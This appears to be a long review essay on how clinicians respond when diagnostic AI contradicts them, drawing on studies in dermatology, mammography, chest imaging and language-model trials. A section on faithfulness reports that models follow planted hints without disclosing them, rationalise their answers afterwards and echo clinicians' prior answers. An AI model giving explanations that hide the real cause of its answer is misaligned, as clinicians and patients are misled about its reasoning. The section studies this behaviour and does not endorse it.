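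Suppose the dermatologist could replace her black box, which is right 90% of the time, with an interpretable classifier that is right 87% of the time. If she defers by default, the classifier's reasons would have to help her correct three more diagnoses in every 100 than they led her to change from right to wrong, to match the black box's accuracy. This could happen, but only a trial could show that it does.

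The clinician may not have to choose between accuracy and interpretability. Blackman and Veerapen's review mentions the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who denies that deep networks necessarily predict better than interpretable models. In *Black-box AI in Medicine*, Mishra argues that simplified models are unlikely to match deep networks on images, because deep networks succeed by tracking more variables than a person can follow. Mishra also argues that doctors don't need explanations to decide when to rely on a model.

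### Explanations added afterwards

An interpretable system is simple enough for a person to follow, like a score that adds a point for each risk factor. Developers more often keep a black-box system and add a second program that produces an explanation of its output. For images, the explanation is usually a heat map, which colours the areas that most affected the result.

Hatherley and colleagues point out that such explanations only approximate what the black box computed. They add that a map of the influential features gives a physician little reason to accept the output, particularly if she disagrees with it. If a heat map highlights the edge of a mole, the dermatologist learns where to look, but not which feature of the edge matters or why it suggests cancer. She has already looked there and seen lines she takes to be harmless.

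Even a complete and correct reason can make a clinician less accurate. Suppose the classifier's label came with the words "because of the faint lines at the edge". A dermatologist who is sure that such lines are harmless may conclude that the classifier has made a beginner's mistake. Suppose the explanations seem wrong to her in 6 of the 8 disagreements in which she is right, and in 9 of the 18 in which she is wrong. If she overrules the classifier each time, she will be right about 87 moles in 100, instead of the 90 she would get right by always deferring. The colleague's reason helped because the two of them could check it in an atlas. Without a check like that, she would be relying on her undetected error to judge the reason that could have exposed it.

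### Human experts are opaque too

Doctors can't always give their reasons either. A dermatologist who recognises a melanoma at a glance may not know which features she recognised it by. *When the Algorithm Speaks First* (Hanhart and Zohar, 2026) discusses Bearman and Ajjawi's argument that human expertise is untraceable in much the same way as an algorithm's output. Bearman and Ajjawi conclude that trying to see inside the black box is misconceived, and that learners should instead become able to work with opacity. Hatherley and colleagues cite a related point from Zerilli and colleagues, that people are often mistaken about their own motives and can invent a rationalisation afterwards. So a colleague who points to faint lines as the reason for her diagnosis may have reacted to something else.

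Hanhart and Zohar agree that human expertise is opaque but think the conclusion does not hold for diagnosis. If a radiologist can't say why a nodule looks malignant, another doctor can still question her, argue with her and hold her responsible.

Questioning a colleague helps even when she can't explain her impression. The dermatologist can ask whether the colleague noticed the old scar under the mole, how many such moles she has seen, and how sure she is. Holding the colleague responsible gives her a motive to be careful, but it doesn't reveal which of them has misread this mole.

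Hanhart and Zohar also think that people and models make different kinds of error. They describe a radiologist's misses as idiosyncratic and largely uncorrelated from one patient to the next, whereas a model makes errors on whole groups of patients in every hospital that uses it. They cite the Epic Sepsis Model, which hundreds of American hospitals used and which missed 67% of septic patients in an outside test. A model's errors do reach more patients, but doctors make systematic errors too. A dermatologist who has learned to misread faint lines will misread them on every patient who has them.

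Hanhart and Zohar describe research by Lebovitz and colleagues, who observed radiologists in three departments of a teaching hospital using algorithms that gave no reasons for their outputs. These outputs regularly differed from the radiologists' own readings. In two departments, the radiologists either accepted or dismissed the outputs without examining them. Only the radiologists in the third department worked out how the algorithm's finding related to their own.

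The difference came from the images. With a chest CT scan, a radiologist could investigate an unexplained mark by scrolling through neighbouring slices, changing the contrast and comparing earlier scans. With a single X-ray of a hand, she could do almost none of this. So clinicians can sometimes investigate a disagreement without the algorithm's reasons, if they have other evidence to check. For a mole, this might be a series of old photographs or a biopsy, though a biopsy is harder on the patient.

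### Do explanations help clinicians catch errors?

The best-known warning comes from a 2023 study by Jabbour and colleagues, in which 457 clinicians diagnosed patients with acute respiratory failure, in some cases after seeing predictions from a deliberately biased AI model. Their accuracy fell by 11.3 percentage points when they saw the biased predictions alone (*Local Deployment of Open-Weight Language Models in Dermatology*) and by 9.1 points among those who also saw explanations (*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, 2026). The explanations therefore recovered only about a fifth of the lost accuracy. Lim and colleagues blame poor design and clinicians' limited knowledge of AI, and they expect better explanations and training to help.

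Later studies give limited support to that hope. Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of imaging AI. Of the 33 studies that measured trust directly, 24 found that explanations increased it. Only six directly tested whether explanations made clinicians less likely to accept wrong outputs, and just two found a benefit. If explanations raise trust without helping clinicians notice errors, they could make a wrong label more dangerous. But most of these studies are weak, since nearly two-thirds had ten clinicians or fewer and the reviewers rated only eight as having a low risk of bias.

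In one of the eight studies, 35 neurosurgeons assessed 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% when they also saw a heat map. The last gain was small enough to be chance, and 31% of the changes the explanations prompted were wrong. In another study, 28 clinicians assessing breast cancer became less accurate as the explanations became more detailed. In a third, 45 emergency physicians saw predictions and heat maps during their ordinary work, and their diagnoses didn't change.

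Ud Din and colleagues also describe a larger experiment, with 92 radiologists and 2,760 decisions. Heat maps, with or without numerical details, did not make the radiologists less likely to rely on wrong suggestions. The researchers had designed these explanations by hand, so we can't blame the result on software that approximated the model poorly.

Explanations that prompt clinicians to make comparisons look more promising. When 16 clinicians saw similar past cases, their accuracy rose from 78.8% to 80.9%. In a study of ten clinicians, accuracy also improved when they saw evidence both for and against a diagnosis. Ud Din and colleagues suggest that comparing cases makes clinicians think about alternatives, whereas they can look at a heat map passively. This is plausible, but the studies are small and the evidence is mixed. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics*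 (2025) cites an experiment by Prinster and colleagues in which radiologists did better with explanations based on features of the image in front of them than with explanations based on typical examples.

### An experiment with moles

Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2024) ran the experiment closest to the dermatologist's situation, reported in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*. They asked 76 dermatologists to classify 16 magnified images as melanomas or harmless moles. In the first phase, the dermatologists saw an AI system's diagnosis of each image. In the second, they saw the same images with a diagnosis and the kind of explanation a colleague might give, which marked a region and named a feature that dermatologists already use, such as radial lines along part of the edge.

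The dermatologists' average accuracy, giving equal weight to melanomas and harmless moles, rose from 79.9% to 82.7%. That is roughly half an extra correct answer per dermatologist. Of the 76 dermatologists, 34 improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. Since the explanations always came second, some of the gain may come from seeing the same images twice.

Chanda and colleagues also tracked the dermatologists' eyes. The dermatologists looked harder when they disagreed with the system, with or without an explanation. Without explanations, their gaze stopped on about 20 points on average when they disagreed and 14 when they agreed. With explanations, the figures were 23 and 17. They also disagreed slightly less often with explanations, in 95 of 753 diagnoses instead of 109.

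Neither result shows whether the explanations exposed the dermatologists' errors or the system's. A dermatologist would also improve by agreeing more often with an accurate system. To show that the reasons help, an experiment has to separate cases the system got right from cases it got wrong.

It is also unclear which clinicians benefit most from explanations. Chanda and colleagues found no relation between dermatologists' experience and how much they benefited. But *Assessing the Real-World Utility* also cites a study by Gaube and colleagues in which explanations helped less experienced clinicians and made no significant difference to experts.

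### Language models that write out their reasons

A language model can give a diagnosis and then argue for it in ordinary medical prose. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) tested whether such explanations help doctors diagnose more accurately. They gave 101 American radiologists 20 published cases, each with a short description and at least one scan. A control group worked without AI. The others saw one of three kinds of answer from GPT-4, with any mistakes left in.

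| What the radiologists saw | Gain in accuracy over no AI | How often they gave GPT-4's diagnosis when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis with little or no explanation | 5.0 points | 25.0% to 30.6% |
| Five possible diagnoses, each with a short justification | 2.5 points | 63.3% to 80.0% |
| One diagnosis with a step-by-step rationale | 12.2 points | 30.4% |

The ranges depend on whether GPT-4's explanation was also wrong. Only the gain from step-by-step rationales was statistically significant. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the rationales helped radiologists recognise and correct GPT-4's errors.

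Their figures support this only in comparison with the list of five diagnoses. Radiologists who saw a rationale adopted wrong diagnoses about as often as those who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation. Part of the rationale group's advantage in accuracy came from GPT-4 itself, which was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step and 75% when it didn't. Spitzer and colleagues also did a separate comparison using only cases in which GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were either right in every format or wrong in every format. In those cases, radiologists with rationales were right 94.0% of the time and those with little or no explanation 89.6%, a difference that wasn't significant.

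The radiologists also may not have checked the steps. They adopted GPT-4's correct diagnoses 94.0% of the time when the rationale was faulty and 90.8% of the time when it was sound. If they had relied on the steps, the faulty ones should have deterred some of them, though they may have recognised the correct diagnosis on other grounds.

In this experiment, persuasive but wrong rationales misled clinicians in about three cases in ten, but wrong diagnoses with little explanation did as much harm. However, GPT-4's rationales led to a wrong diagnosis in only four of the 20 cases, and newer models' rationales may be more persuasive. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, calls it plausible that fluent, confident language strengthens automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output even when it is wrong. None of the studies it found had tested this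 directly.

### Are the stated reasons the real ones?

Researchers call an explanation faithful if it reflects what produced the answer. An explanation can be medically correct without being faithful. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) names faithfulness as the clearest gap in current tests of medical language models. It cites Turpin and colleagues, who showed in 2023 that irrelevant features of a prompt could steer a model's answer without appearing in its explanation. In 2025, Arcuschin and colleagues found that models also rationalise their answers afterwards when nobody has tried to bias them, some far more often than others.

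In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) tested ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini Pro 2.5 on 100 medical exam questions. Newer versions have since replaced these commercial models. Each model had to quote the passage in the question that supported each step of its reasoning. The researchers then blacked out one quoted passage at a time and asked the question again. The answer changed only about 10% of the time, which they take as a sign that the stated steps often don't determine the answer.

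This inference is weaker than it looks, because exam questions often contain several clues to the same disease. A dermatologist who had named five signs of melanoma would probably keep her diagnosis if somebody covered one of them, and that wouldn't make her reasons insincere. Afolabi and colleagues acknowledge that removing one step at a time can't capture how the steps work together.

Their experiment with hints is more convincing. In each question, they told the models that a particular wrong option was correct. The models chose that option in 74% to 85% of cases, and their accuracy fell by 65 to 74 percentage points. ChatGPT and Gemini almost never mentioned the hint in their explanations, and Claude mentioned it about half the time. A doctor who read an explanation that omitted the hint would have seen a medical argument for an answer that the model gave because of the hint.

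Something similar could happen in a clinic if a language model reads a photograph along with a referral letter that says "probable melanoma". The model might repeat the referring doctor's suspicion and support it with remarks about colour and border. The dermatologist would then think two independent sources had contradicted her when there was only one.

A faithful explanation doesn't guarantee a correct answer, either. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) used 150 medical exam questions and found that correct answers often came with less faithful explanations than incorrect answers did. So even if the dermatologist could tell which explanations were faithful, she couldn't assume that the diagnoses that came with them were more likely to be right.

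Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, want to discourage people from asking models for reasons at all. They argue that written reasoning makes a model seem to understand its subject, which makes people more willing to defer to it. They also point out that users often see only a summary of the model's reasoning, which a smaller model may have written.

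Their advice goes too far for a clinician who can check what she reads. Lim and colleagues discuss the distinction between an explanation, which gives the actual cause of a decision, and a justification, which gives good grounds for it. If a language model writes that faint radial lines along part of a mole's edge are a sign of melanoma, the dermatologist can look for the lines and check the claim in an atlas. She may discover her own error this way even if the lines did not affect the model's answer.

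She usually needs a faithful explanation to discover the system's error. If a surgeon's ink caused the system to label a mole "malignant", a faithful explanation would mention the ink and give her a good reason to overrule the label. An unfaithful one might mention only the mole's border and colour. What it said about them could be true, but she would have no hint that the ink had caused the label.

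Lim and colleagues compare a model built to justify every decision to a skilled rhetorician who can make a convincing case for anything. The dermatologist can test for this by asking the model to argue that the mole is benign. If it argues equally well for both diagnoses, its persuasiveness isn't evidence for either, but each argument may still contain a claim about the mole that she can check.

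## What do clinicians do when an algorithm contradicts them, and how does it turn out?

Many studies of clinicians contradicted by an algorithm report only how accurate the clinicians were in the end, not when they followed its advice or whether that advice was right. Suppose the dermatologist and the classifier disagree about 26 moles, she is right about 8 of them, and she follows the classifier on 13. If it was right about all 13, she ends up right about 21 of the 26, because she also keeps her 8 correct verdicts. If it was wrong about 8 of the 13, she ends up right about only 5, because she gives up all her correct verdicts. To tell these cases apart, a study has to count separately how often clinicians follow right advice, refuse right advice, follow wrong advice and refuse wrong advice.

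Studies of ordinary practice can rarely count all four, because when a clinician dismisses a warning, usually nobody examines the patient further to find out whether it was right.

### Breast cancer screening

In Germany's breast screening programme, two radiologists independently read each woman's mammograms. If either finds them suspicious, the two discuss the case with a senior colleague and decide whether to recall the woman for more tests. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, followed more than 460,000 women at 12 sites where radiologists could choose to use software that also rated the images. If a radiologist using the software judged an examination normal but the software rated it highly suspicious, an alert marked the suspicious area and prompted her to accept or reject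 the suggestion. She was then in much the same position as the dermatologist, because the software had contradicted her own verdict.

Radiologists saw this alert in 2,233 examinations. They accepted it in 1,077 (48%) and rejected it in 1,156. The accepted alerts led to 204 diagnoses of breast cancer, which the researchers say the programme would otherwise have missed. Of the other 873 accepted alerts, 337 led to a recall but no cancer diagnosis, and 536 were discussed among colleagues but did not lead to a recall.

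Nobody yet knows how many of the 1,156 rejected alerts were right. Eisemann and colleagues plan to follow the women for two to three years to find out. Even if none of those women had cancer, the software was right in 9% of all the disagreements. It may well have been wrong in most of them, as expected when a disease is rare, but radiologists found about one cancer for every five alerts they accepted. Some of those discoveries may not have helped the patient, because 61 of the 204 cancers were ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form that doesn't always become dangerous.

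The software also tagged examinations as normal, and radiologists sent 8,032 of these for discussion anyway. Some of the radiologists had not seen the tag, because often only one of the two readers used the software. They recalled 1,905 of the women and found 20 cancers. The tag was therefore nearly always right, but discussing these examinations despite it saved a few women from a missed diagnosis.

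Overall, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women when at least one of them used the software and 5.7 when neither did, with similar recall rates. The study was not randomised, and some radiologists preferred to read the easier examinations with the software, so these rates depend on a statistical correction. AI support also increased cancer detection in a randomised trial called MASAI, by 29% without more false positives, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload*.

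A newer German study, *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* (Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues, 2026), lets us compare disagreements in both directions. Two radiologists read the mammograms of 15,356 women without seeing the software's ratings. A panel that could see the ratings then reviewed every examination that a radiologist or the software had flagged. Subtracting the published totals from one another gives the following results.

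| Who flagged the examination | Examinations | Women recalled | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| A radiologist and the software | 362 | 275 | 92 |
| Only the software | 861 | 149 | 10 |
| Only a radiologist | 1,041 | 414 | 13 |

The panel eventually found cancer in about 1.2% of the women flagged only by a radiologist and about 1.2% of those flagged only by the software. But it recalled 40% of the first group and 17% of the second. One likely reason is that the radiologist who had raised the flag sat on the panel and could argue for it. The panel may have been right to dismiss the software's other 712 flags, but if any of those women had an undetected cancer, the software performed better than the table suggests.

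The software and the radiologists also missed different types of cancer. All nine invasive cancers that only the software found were of a type that usually grows slowly. Four of the 13 that it missed were triple-negative, an aggressive type. A panel that had adopted the software's verdicts would have found nearly as many cancers as the two radiologists (102 against 105), but would have missed some of the most dangerous.

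### Chest scans

In chest imaging, software and radiologists disagree much more often, and radiologists seem to have better reason to ignore the software. *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* (Woznitza, Smith and colleagues, 2026) covers 93,326 X-rays requested by British general practitioners. The software's findings differed from the radiology report on 30% of them. Experts reviewed 26,505 of these disagreements and found something that called for action in 4,994, or 19%. (The abstract gives 6,750, but that figure apparently includes 1,756 disagreements that nobody reviewed.) The reviewers rejected as false alarms 82% of the lung nodules the software had reported on the disputed X-rays.

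Still, ignoring the software was sometimes harmful. Of 558 people who turned out to have lung cancer, 53 had an X-ray that was abnormal according to the software but normal according to the report, while 22 had the reverse. The 53 waited a median of 106 days for their diagnosis, compared with 38 days for patients whose X-rays were abnormal according to both. Some of the 53 may not be cases where clinicians rejected correct advice, since the software could have flagged something other than the cancer.

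*AI in Lung Nodules on Chest CT* reports even worse results for the software. On 84% of 650 chest scans from ordinary practice, the software and the radiologist's report differed about the presence, number, size or location of nodules. A thoracic radiologist reviewed the disputed scans and agreed with the original report in all but two. By that standard, radiologists who rejected the software's advice were almost always right. But the standard was another radiologist's judgment rather than a biopsy or a later scan, so any mistake that radiologists share would have counted as correct.

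### When the advice is wrong

Experimenters can avoid the problem of missing outcomes by using cases with known answers. They can also plant errors in the advice, which makes wrong advice common enough to study.

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes the best-known experiment of this kind, by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on the standard scale of suspicion, with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. When the suggestion was correct, radiologists at every level of experience gave the correct rating about 80% of the time, so they departed from correct advice about one time in five. When it was wrong, inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating 19.8% of the time, moderately experienced ones 24.8% and very experienced ones 45.5%.

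These effects were large, and experience only partly protected the radiologists from them. But the suggestions in the experiment were wrong much more often than a hospital should accept from real software, and the first ten were all correct, which encouraged the radiologists to trust them.

The people who followed a wrong suggestion also may not all have been biased. If the dermatologist defers to her classifier every time, she follows wrong advice in 8 of every 26 disagreements, but she still does better than if she had kept her own verdicts. A clinician shows automation bias in the blameworthy sense only if she gives the advice more weight than its record deserves or ignores a sign of error that she could have noticed. The radiologists may have done both, but we can't tell just from the share of wrong suggestions they followed.

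A comparison with unaided judgement is more informative. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated diagnostic study of 223 healthcare professionals, in which wrong AI advice pushed accuracy well below what they achieved without advice. Right advice multiplied their chance of a correct decision by ten. (That presumably refers to the odds, since a probability could rise tenfold only if it started below 10%.)

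#### Errors planted in a chatbot's answers

Later trials have tested language models in the same way. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases in 2025. All had taken a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output critically. All could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, but for half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. About 70% of participants consulted the recommendations, according to NEJM Clinician.

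The physicians with unaltered recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those with the planted errors scored 73.3%. For the leading diagnosis alone, the figures were 90.5% and 76.1%. If that last difference came entirely from the three altered cases, the errors lowered accuracy in those cases by nearly 30 percentage points. So the course did not fully protect the physicians from the errors, but we can't tell whether it helped, because every participant had taken it. The trial also had no group without AI, so we can't tell whether physicians with flawed advice did worse than they would have done alone.

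*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a follow-up trial of a possible remedy. In it, 72 physicians with AI training saw recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, which again contained serious errors in three of six cases. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and a rating of each recommendation, shown as a coloured traffic light and a number. Each rating was an average from three language models of different families. Physicians who saw these signals scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who didn't.

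This is a promising result, because the signal gave physicians a second opinion on the algorithm that didn't depend on their own disputed reasoning. But the overall score combines how often they refused wrong advice with how often they accepted right advice, and a hospital would want to know both. The researchers also planted the errors themselves. Other language models might easily recognise planted errors but miss one that ChatGPT made on its own, if their training data resembled ChatGPT's.

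#### When errors are rare

Trials that plant errors show how vulnerable clinicians are to bad advice, but not how much harm it does in practice, which depends on how often the advice is wrong. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists diagnosed lung tissue with and without a model's predictions. The model was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations. In 12 of these, the pathologist's diagnosis met the researchers' strict definition of harm from adopting a wrong prediction. That is a tenth of the model's errors, but only 0.2% of all observations. Accuracy fell for other reasons in another 20 observations, and improvements were more common than losses.

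The total is low mostly because the model was accurate. If the model had been wrong half the time and the pathologists had adopted its errors at the same rate, they would have made such mistakes in about 5% of observations. The model may be less accurate in a hospital with different patients and equipment, so it could cause more harm there even if clinicians adopt its errors at the same rate.

### How much do clinicians move?

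Clinicians trust algorithms too much in some experiments and too little in others. In an experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight, which makes a radiologist keep her own verdict too often when the AI disagrees. They also ignored the errors they had in common with the AI, which makes a radiologist too confident when it agrees.

Two papers about the same 157 British GPs measured this weight directly. The GPs read 20 descriptions of imaginary patients, estimated each patient's risk of bowel cancer and said whether they would make an urgent referral. They then saw the estimate of a cancer risk calculator and could revise their answers. Pálfi, Arora and Kostopoulou (2022), in *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement*, calculated the share of the distance to the algorithm that each GP moved:

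(initial estimate − final estimate) / (initial estimate − algorithm's estimate)

A GP who first estimated 20%, saw the algorithm's estimate of 10% and settled on 14% would score 0.6, having moved 60% of the way to the algorithm's estimate. The average score was 0.54, which suggests that overall the GPs treated the algorithm as about as good as themselves. But they ignored the algorithm in 29% of responses, adopted its estimate in full in 27%, and settled near the middle in only 12%. The more confident they were in their first estimate, the less they changed it.

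*Using cancer risk algorithms to improve risk estimates and referral decisions* (Kostopoulou, Arora and Pálfi, 2022) reports that the share of GPs' referral decisions that were appropriate rose from 63% to 68%. The researchers counted a referral as appropriate if the algorithm itself put the risk at 3% or more, the threshold in English guidance. The patients were imaginary, so there were no diagnoses to check the decisions against. The increase therefore shows that the GPs agreed more with the algorithm, and it is evidence of better decisions only if the algorithm was right.

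The GPs reversed only 3% of their decisions, about equally often in each direction. But they changed their inclination to refer much more readily when the algorithm's risk estimate was above their own than when it was below. One GP wrote that a low estimate "doesn't really influence if I change my answers". This asymmetry may be sensible when deciding whether to refer, since a missed cancer is usually worse than an unnecessary referral. It doesn't justify giving low estimates less weight when judging how likely cancer is, because they can be as accurate as high ones.

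Reading about the algorithm's development and accuracy made no detectable difference to GPs' decisions, though it did make them like the algorithm more. This suggests that publishing an algorithm's track record may not change what clinicians do in a particular case, even when it shows that the algorithm is more reliable than they are.

#### All four outcomes

Another dermatology study best separates the four outcomes. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 physicians, mostly qualified dermatologists, to each answer 16 multiple-choice questions about skin disease. After answering each question, the physicians saw the answer from a language model that searches medical literature and cites its sources, and they could then change their own.

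In 171 cases the physician was wrong and the system was right, and the physicians adopted the right answer in 110 of these (64%). In another 48 cases the physician was right and the system was wrong, and the physicians followed the wrong answer in 17 of these (35%). Their accuracy across all the questions rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

The physicians were far from always following the system's advice, but they would have done better if they had. They ended up right in 141 of those 219 cases, whereas always adopting the system's answer would have made them right in 171. When they rejected its advice in these cases, they were right only a third of the time. Across all 736 answers, the published figures imply that the system was right 87.5% of the time, about five percentage points more than the physicians who could consult it. If the dermatologist in the mole example followed right and wrong advice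 as often as these physicians did, she would judge about 89 moles in 100 correctly, almost as many as if she always deferred.

The physicians relied heavily on the citations. When they thought at least one source supported the system's answer, they adopted 77% of right answers and 65% of wrong ones. When they saw no support, they adopted 34% and 8%. Since they judged the citations themselves, the difference may partly reflect how plausible they found the answer. The citations were useful overall, because the system was right more often when they supported its answer. But evidence that comes with advice can also mislead, and most physicians gave up a correct answer for a wrong one that a citation seemed to support.

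#### Experience

How much a clinician gains from following advice depends on how reliable she is herself. In a Singapore study, *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography*, the software was right in 55% of its disagreements with consultants, 63% with senior residents and 67% with junior residents. Most of these disagreements concerned cancers, so the test must have contained many more cancers than ordinary screening does.

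All three groups would have made more correct readings if they had adopted the software's verdict, and the junior residents would have gained the most. But their agreement with the software hardly rose when they could see its output. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, it went from 0.54 to 0.60 for junior residents, 0.59 to 0.62 for senior residents and 0.66 to 0.71 for consultants. None of these changes was statistically significant. Even the junior residents seem to have kept most of their disagreements with the software.

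### Do clinicians and algorithms do better together?

In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), a meta-analysis of 106 experiments from many fields, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone found that people with AI did better on average than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The combinations tended to do worse than the better of the two on tasks that involved making a decision, and better on tasks that involved creating something. People often defend human oversight on the ground that a clinician and an algorithm together will outperform either alone. In these experiments, the combination usually beat both when people were better than the AI, but usually did worse than the AI when the AI was better.

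A plausible explanation for that last pattern is that people who are better than the AI at a task are probably also better at recognising when it is wrong. Someone who is worse than the AI has to judge advice that she couldn't have produced herself. The dermatologist with a hidden error has to do this on the moles where she most needs help.

In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 50 American physicians to diagnose written cases with or without GPT-4. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports median scores of 76% with the model and 74% with conventional resources, a difference small enough to be chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians with conventional resources. We can't infer that the physicians saw the right answer and rejected it, because the trial didn't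 separate right advice from wrong, and a physician could also fail to benefit because she asked the model a poor question.

The follow-up trial, *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026), removed much of that uncertainty by controlling what the model received. It gave 70 clinicians a version of GPT-4 that diagnosed the case itself, then listed where it and the clinician agreed and disagreed, with comments on each diagnosis. Clinicians scored 75% with conventional resources, 85% if they saw the AI's analysis before giving their own and 82% if they saw it afterwards. The AI alone averaged 87%, which was not significantly higher than the scores of the clinicians who used it.

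Among clinicians who answered before seeing the AI's analysis, the score for final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after they saw it and fell in 12. The remaining cases, more than half of the total, may include both correct and incorrect advice that the clinicians rejected.

In the study by Everett and colleagues, the AI also appeared to adapt its answer to the clinician's when she answered first. It received her answer along with the case, and in a sample of 58 cases, its supposedly independent list included all three of her initial diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when the AI answered first. If the dermatologist tells a language model that she thinks a mole is benign and the model agrees, she may be hearing her own opinion again. She can avoid this, and still benefit from committing to a verdict first, by not telling the model her verdict.

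Other recent results fit the meta-analysis. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), clinicians who use language models do better on average than clinicians alone on several measures of diagnosis, though the size of the gain varies and many of the studies are at risk of bias. It also cites a trial of treatment decisions in which physicians improved with GPT-4 but did not automatically outperform GPT-4 alone. Novices can gain a great deal. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, 68 students named the correct disease 77.5% of the time with a language model and 32.4% without one. On one rare disease, the figures were 85.3% and zero. Students who could not have made that diagnosis themselves presumably adopted the model's answer more than they weighed it.

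Using an algorithm can also change the kind of error clinicians make. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* tested radiologists on 758 mammograms, half of which showed cancer. With AI support, the radiologists correctly cleared 69 more of the healthy women but missed 23 more of the cancers. Both changes brought them closer to the AI, which called far fewer mammograms suspicious than they did on their own. Their total of correct readings rose from 571 to 617, close to the AI's 625, but a patient with one of those 23 cancers would have been safer without the software.

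### Loss of skill

These experiments treat a clinician's own reliability as fixed, but regular use of an algorithm may change it. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied this at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors spot growths in the bowel during colonoscopy. They compared examinations done without AI before and after its introduction. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of patients before and 22.4% after.

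The study observed ordinary practice and didn't assign doctors at random, so the fall may have other causes, such as changes in which patients doctors examined without AI or in how busy the centres were. Still, the doctors were experienced, and the proposed mechanism is plausible. Someone who expects a machine to point out growths may search less carefully and then struggle to return to careful searching.

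If the dermatologist's reliability fell by the same six percentage points, from 80% to 74%, the classifier would be right in 76% of their disagreements instead of 69%. She would have more reason to defer, which could give her even less practice at judging for herself. She would also make six more errors per 100 moles whenever the software was unavailable. A clinic that relied on her to notice when the classifier was failing on a new kind of patient would have a weaker safeguard than it thought.

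Clinicians can also learn from algorithms. The British GPs' first estimates were closer to the calculator's in the second session than in the first; the average gap fell from 17.3 to 15.7 percentage points. The improvement is small and counts as learning only if the calculator was right, but several GPs commented that they had learned something. They had to give each estimate before seeing the calculator's, so they got feedback on their own judgment. During a colonoscopy with AI, the software marks a growth while the doctor is still looking for it, so she often can't tell whether she would have found it herself. This difference suggests that clinicians may keep more of their skill if they judge before seeing the algorithm's answer, although none of these studies compared the two procedures directly.

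### Why useful advice has to contradict

In 2019, McLennan, Meyer and colleagues asked students in their first days at two Munich universities what should happen when a physician and a "well-tested and accurate" algorithm disagree about treatment (*German medical students´ views regarding artificial intelligence in medicine*, 2022). Of 833 students, 82.5% agreed that the physician's judgement should prevail, and 8.4% that the algorithm's should. The students had no clinical experience and answered before modern chatbots existed, so their answers are weak evidence of how doctors behave now.

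Practising clinicians give more varied answers. Most cardiologists in *Alignment Between Cardiologists and AI-Driven Diagnostic Systems* said that if AI contradicted them about heart disease, they would order more tests or consult a colleague. A few said they would do nothing. Seeking more evidence is a good response where possible, since a new test can expose an error that rechecking can't. But the cardiologists may have said what they thought they ought to say. The British GPs, who had no further tests to order, often ignored the algorithm.

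Partridge, Gillespie and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Views of Dermatologists, General Practitioners, and Melanographers*, interviewed 30 clinicians who look for melanoma, most of whom had used AI. The experienced ones typically made their own decision first, worried that the AI might otherwise influence them, and then used it for reassurance. They treated it as a real second opinion only in a small number of uncertain cases. One dermatologist described turning off software that circled every small change in a patient's moles. Many thought AI was most useful to beginners, but feared that beginners would rely on it too much, fail to develop their own judgement and miss its errors.

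A clinician who consults an algorithm only for reassurance gives up most of what it could add. Its agreement can justifiably make her more confident, but it can't correct a wrong diagnosis. Marwaha, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Paradox of Dissonant Predictions* that an algorithm can outperform a physician only by sometimes contradicting her, yet physicians don't know what to do with information that conflicts with their beliefs.

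Arithmetic supports the first half of the paradox. If the classifier is right about 90 moles in 100 and the dermatologist is right about 80, there must be at least 10 on which it is right and contradicts her. An algorithm that always agreed with her would make the same errors she does, so it would be exactly as reliable as she is.

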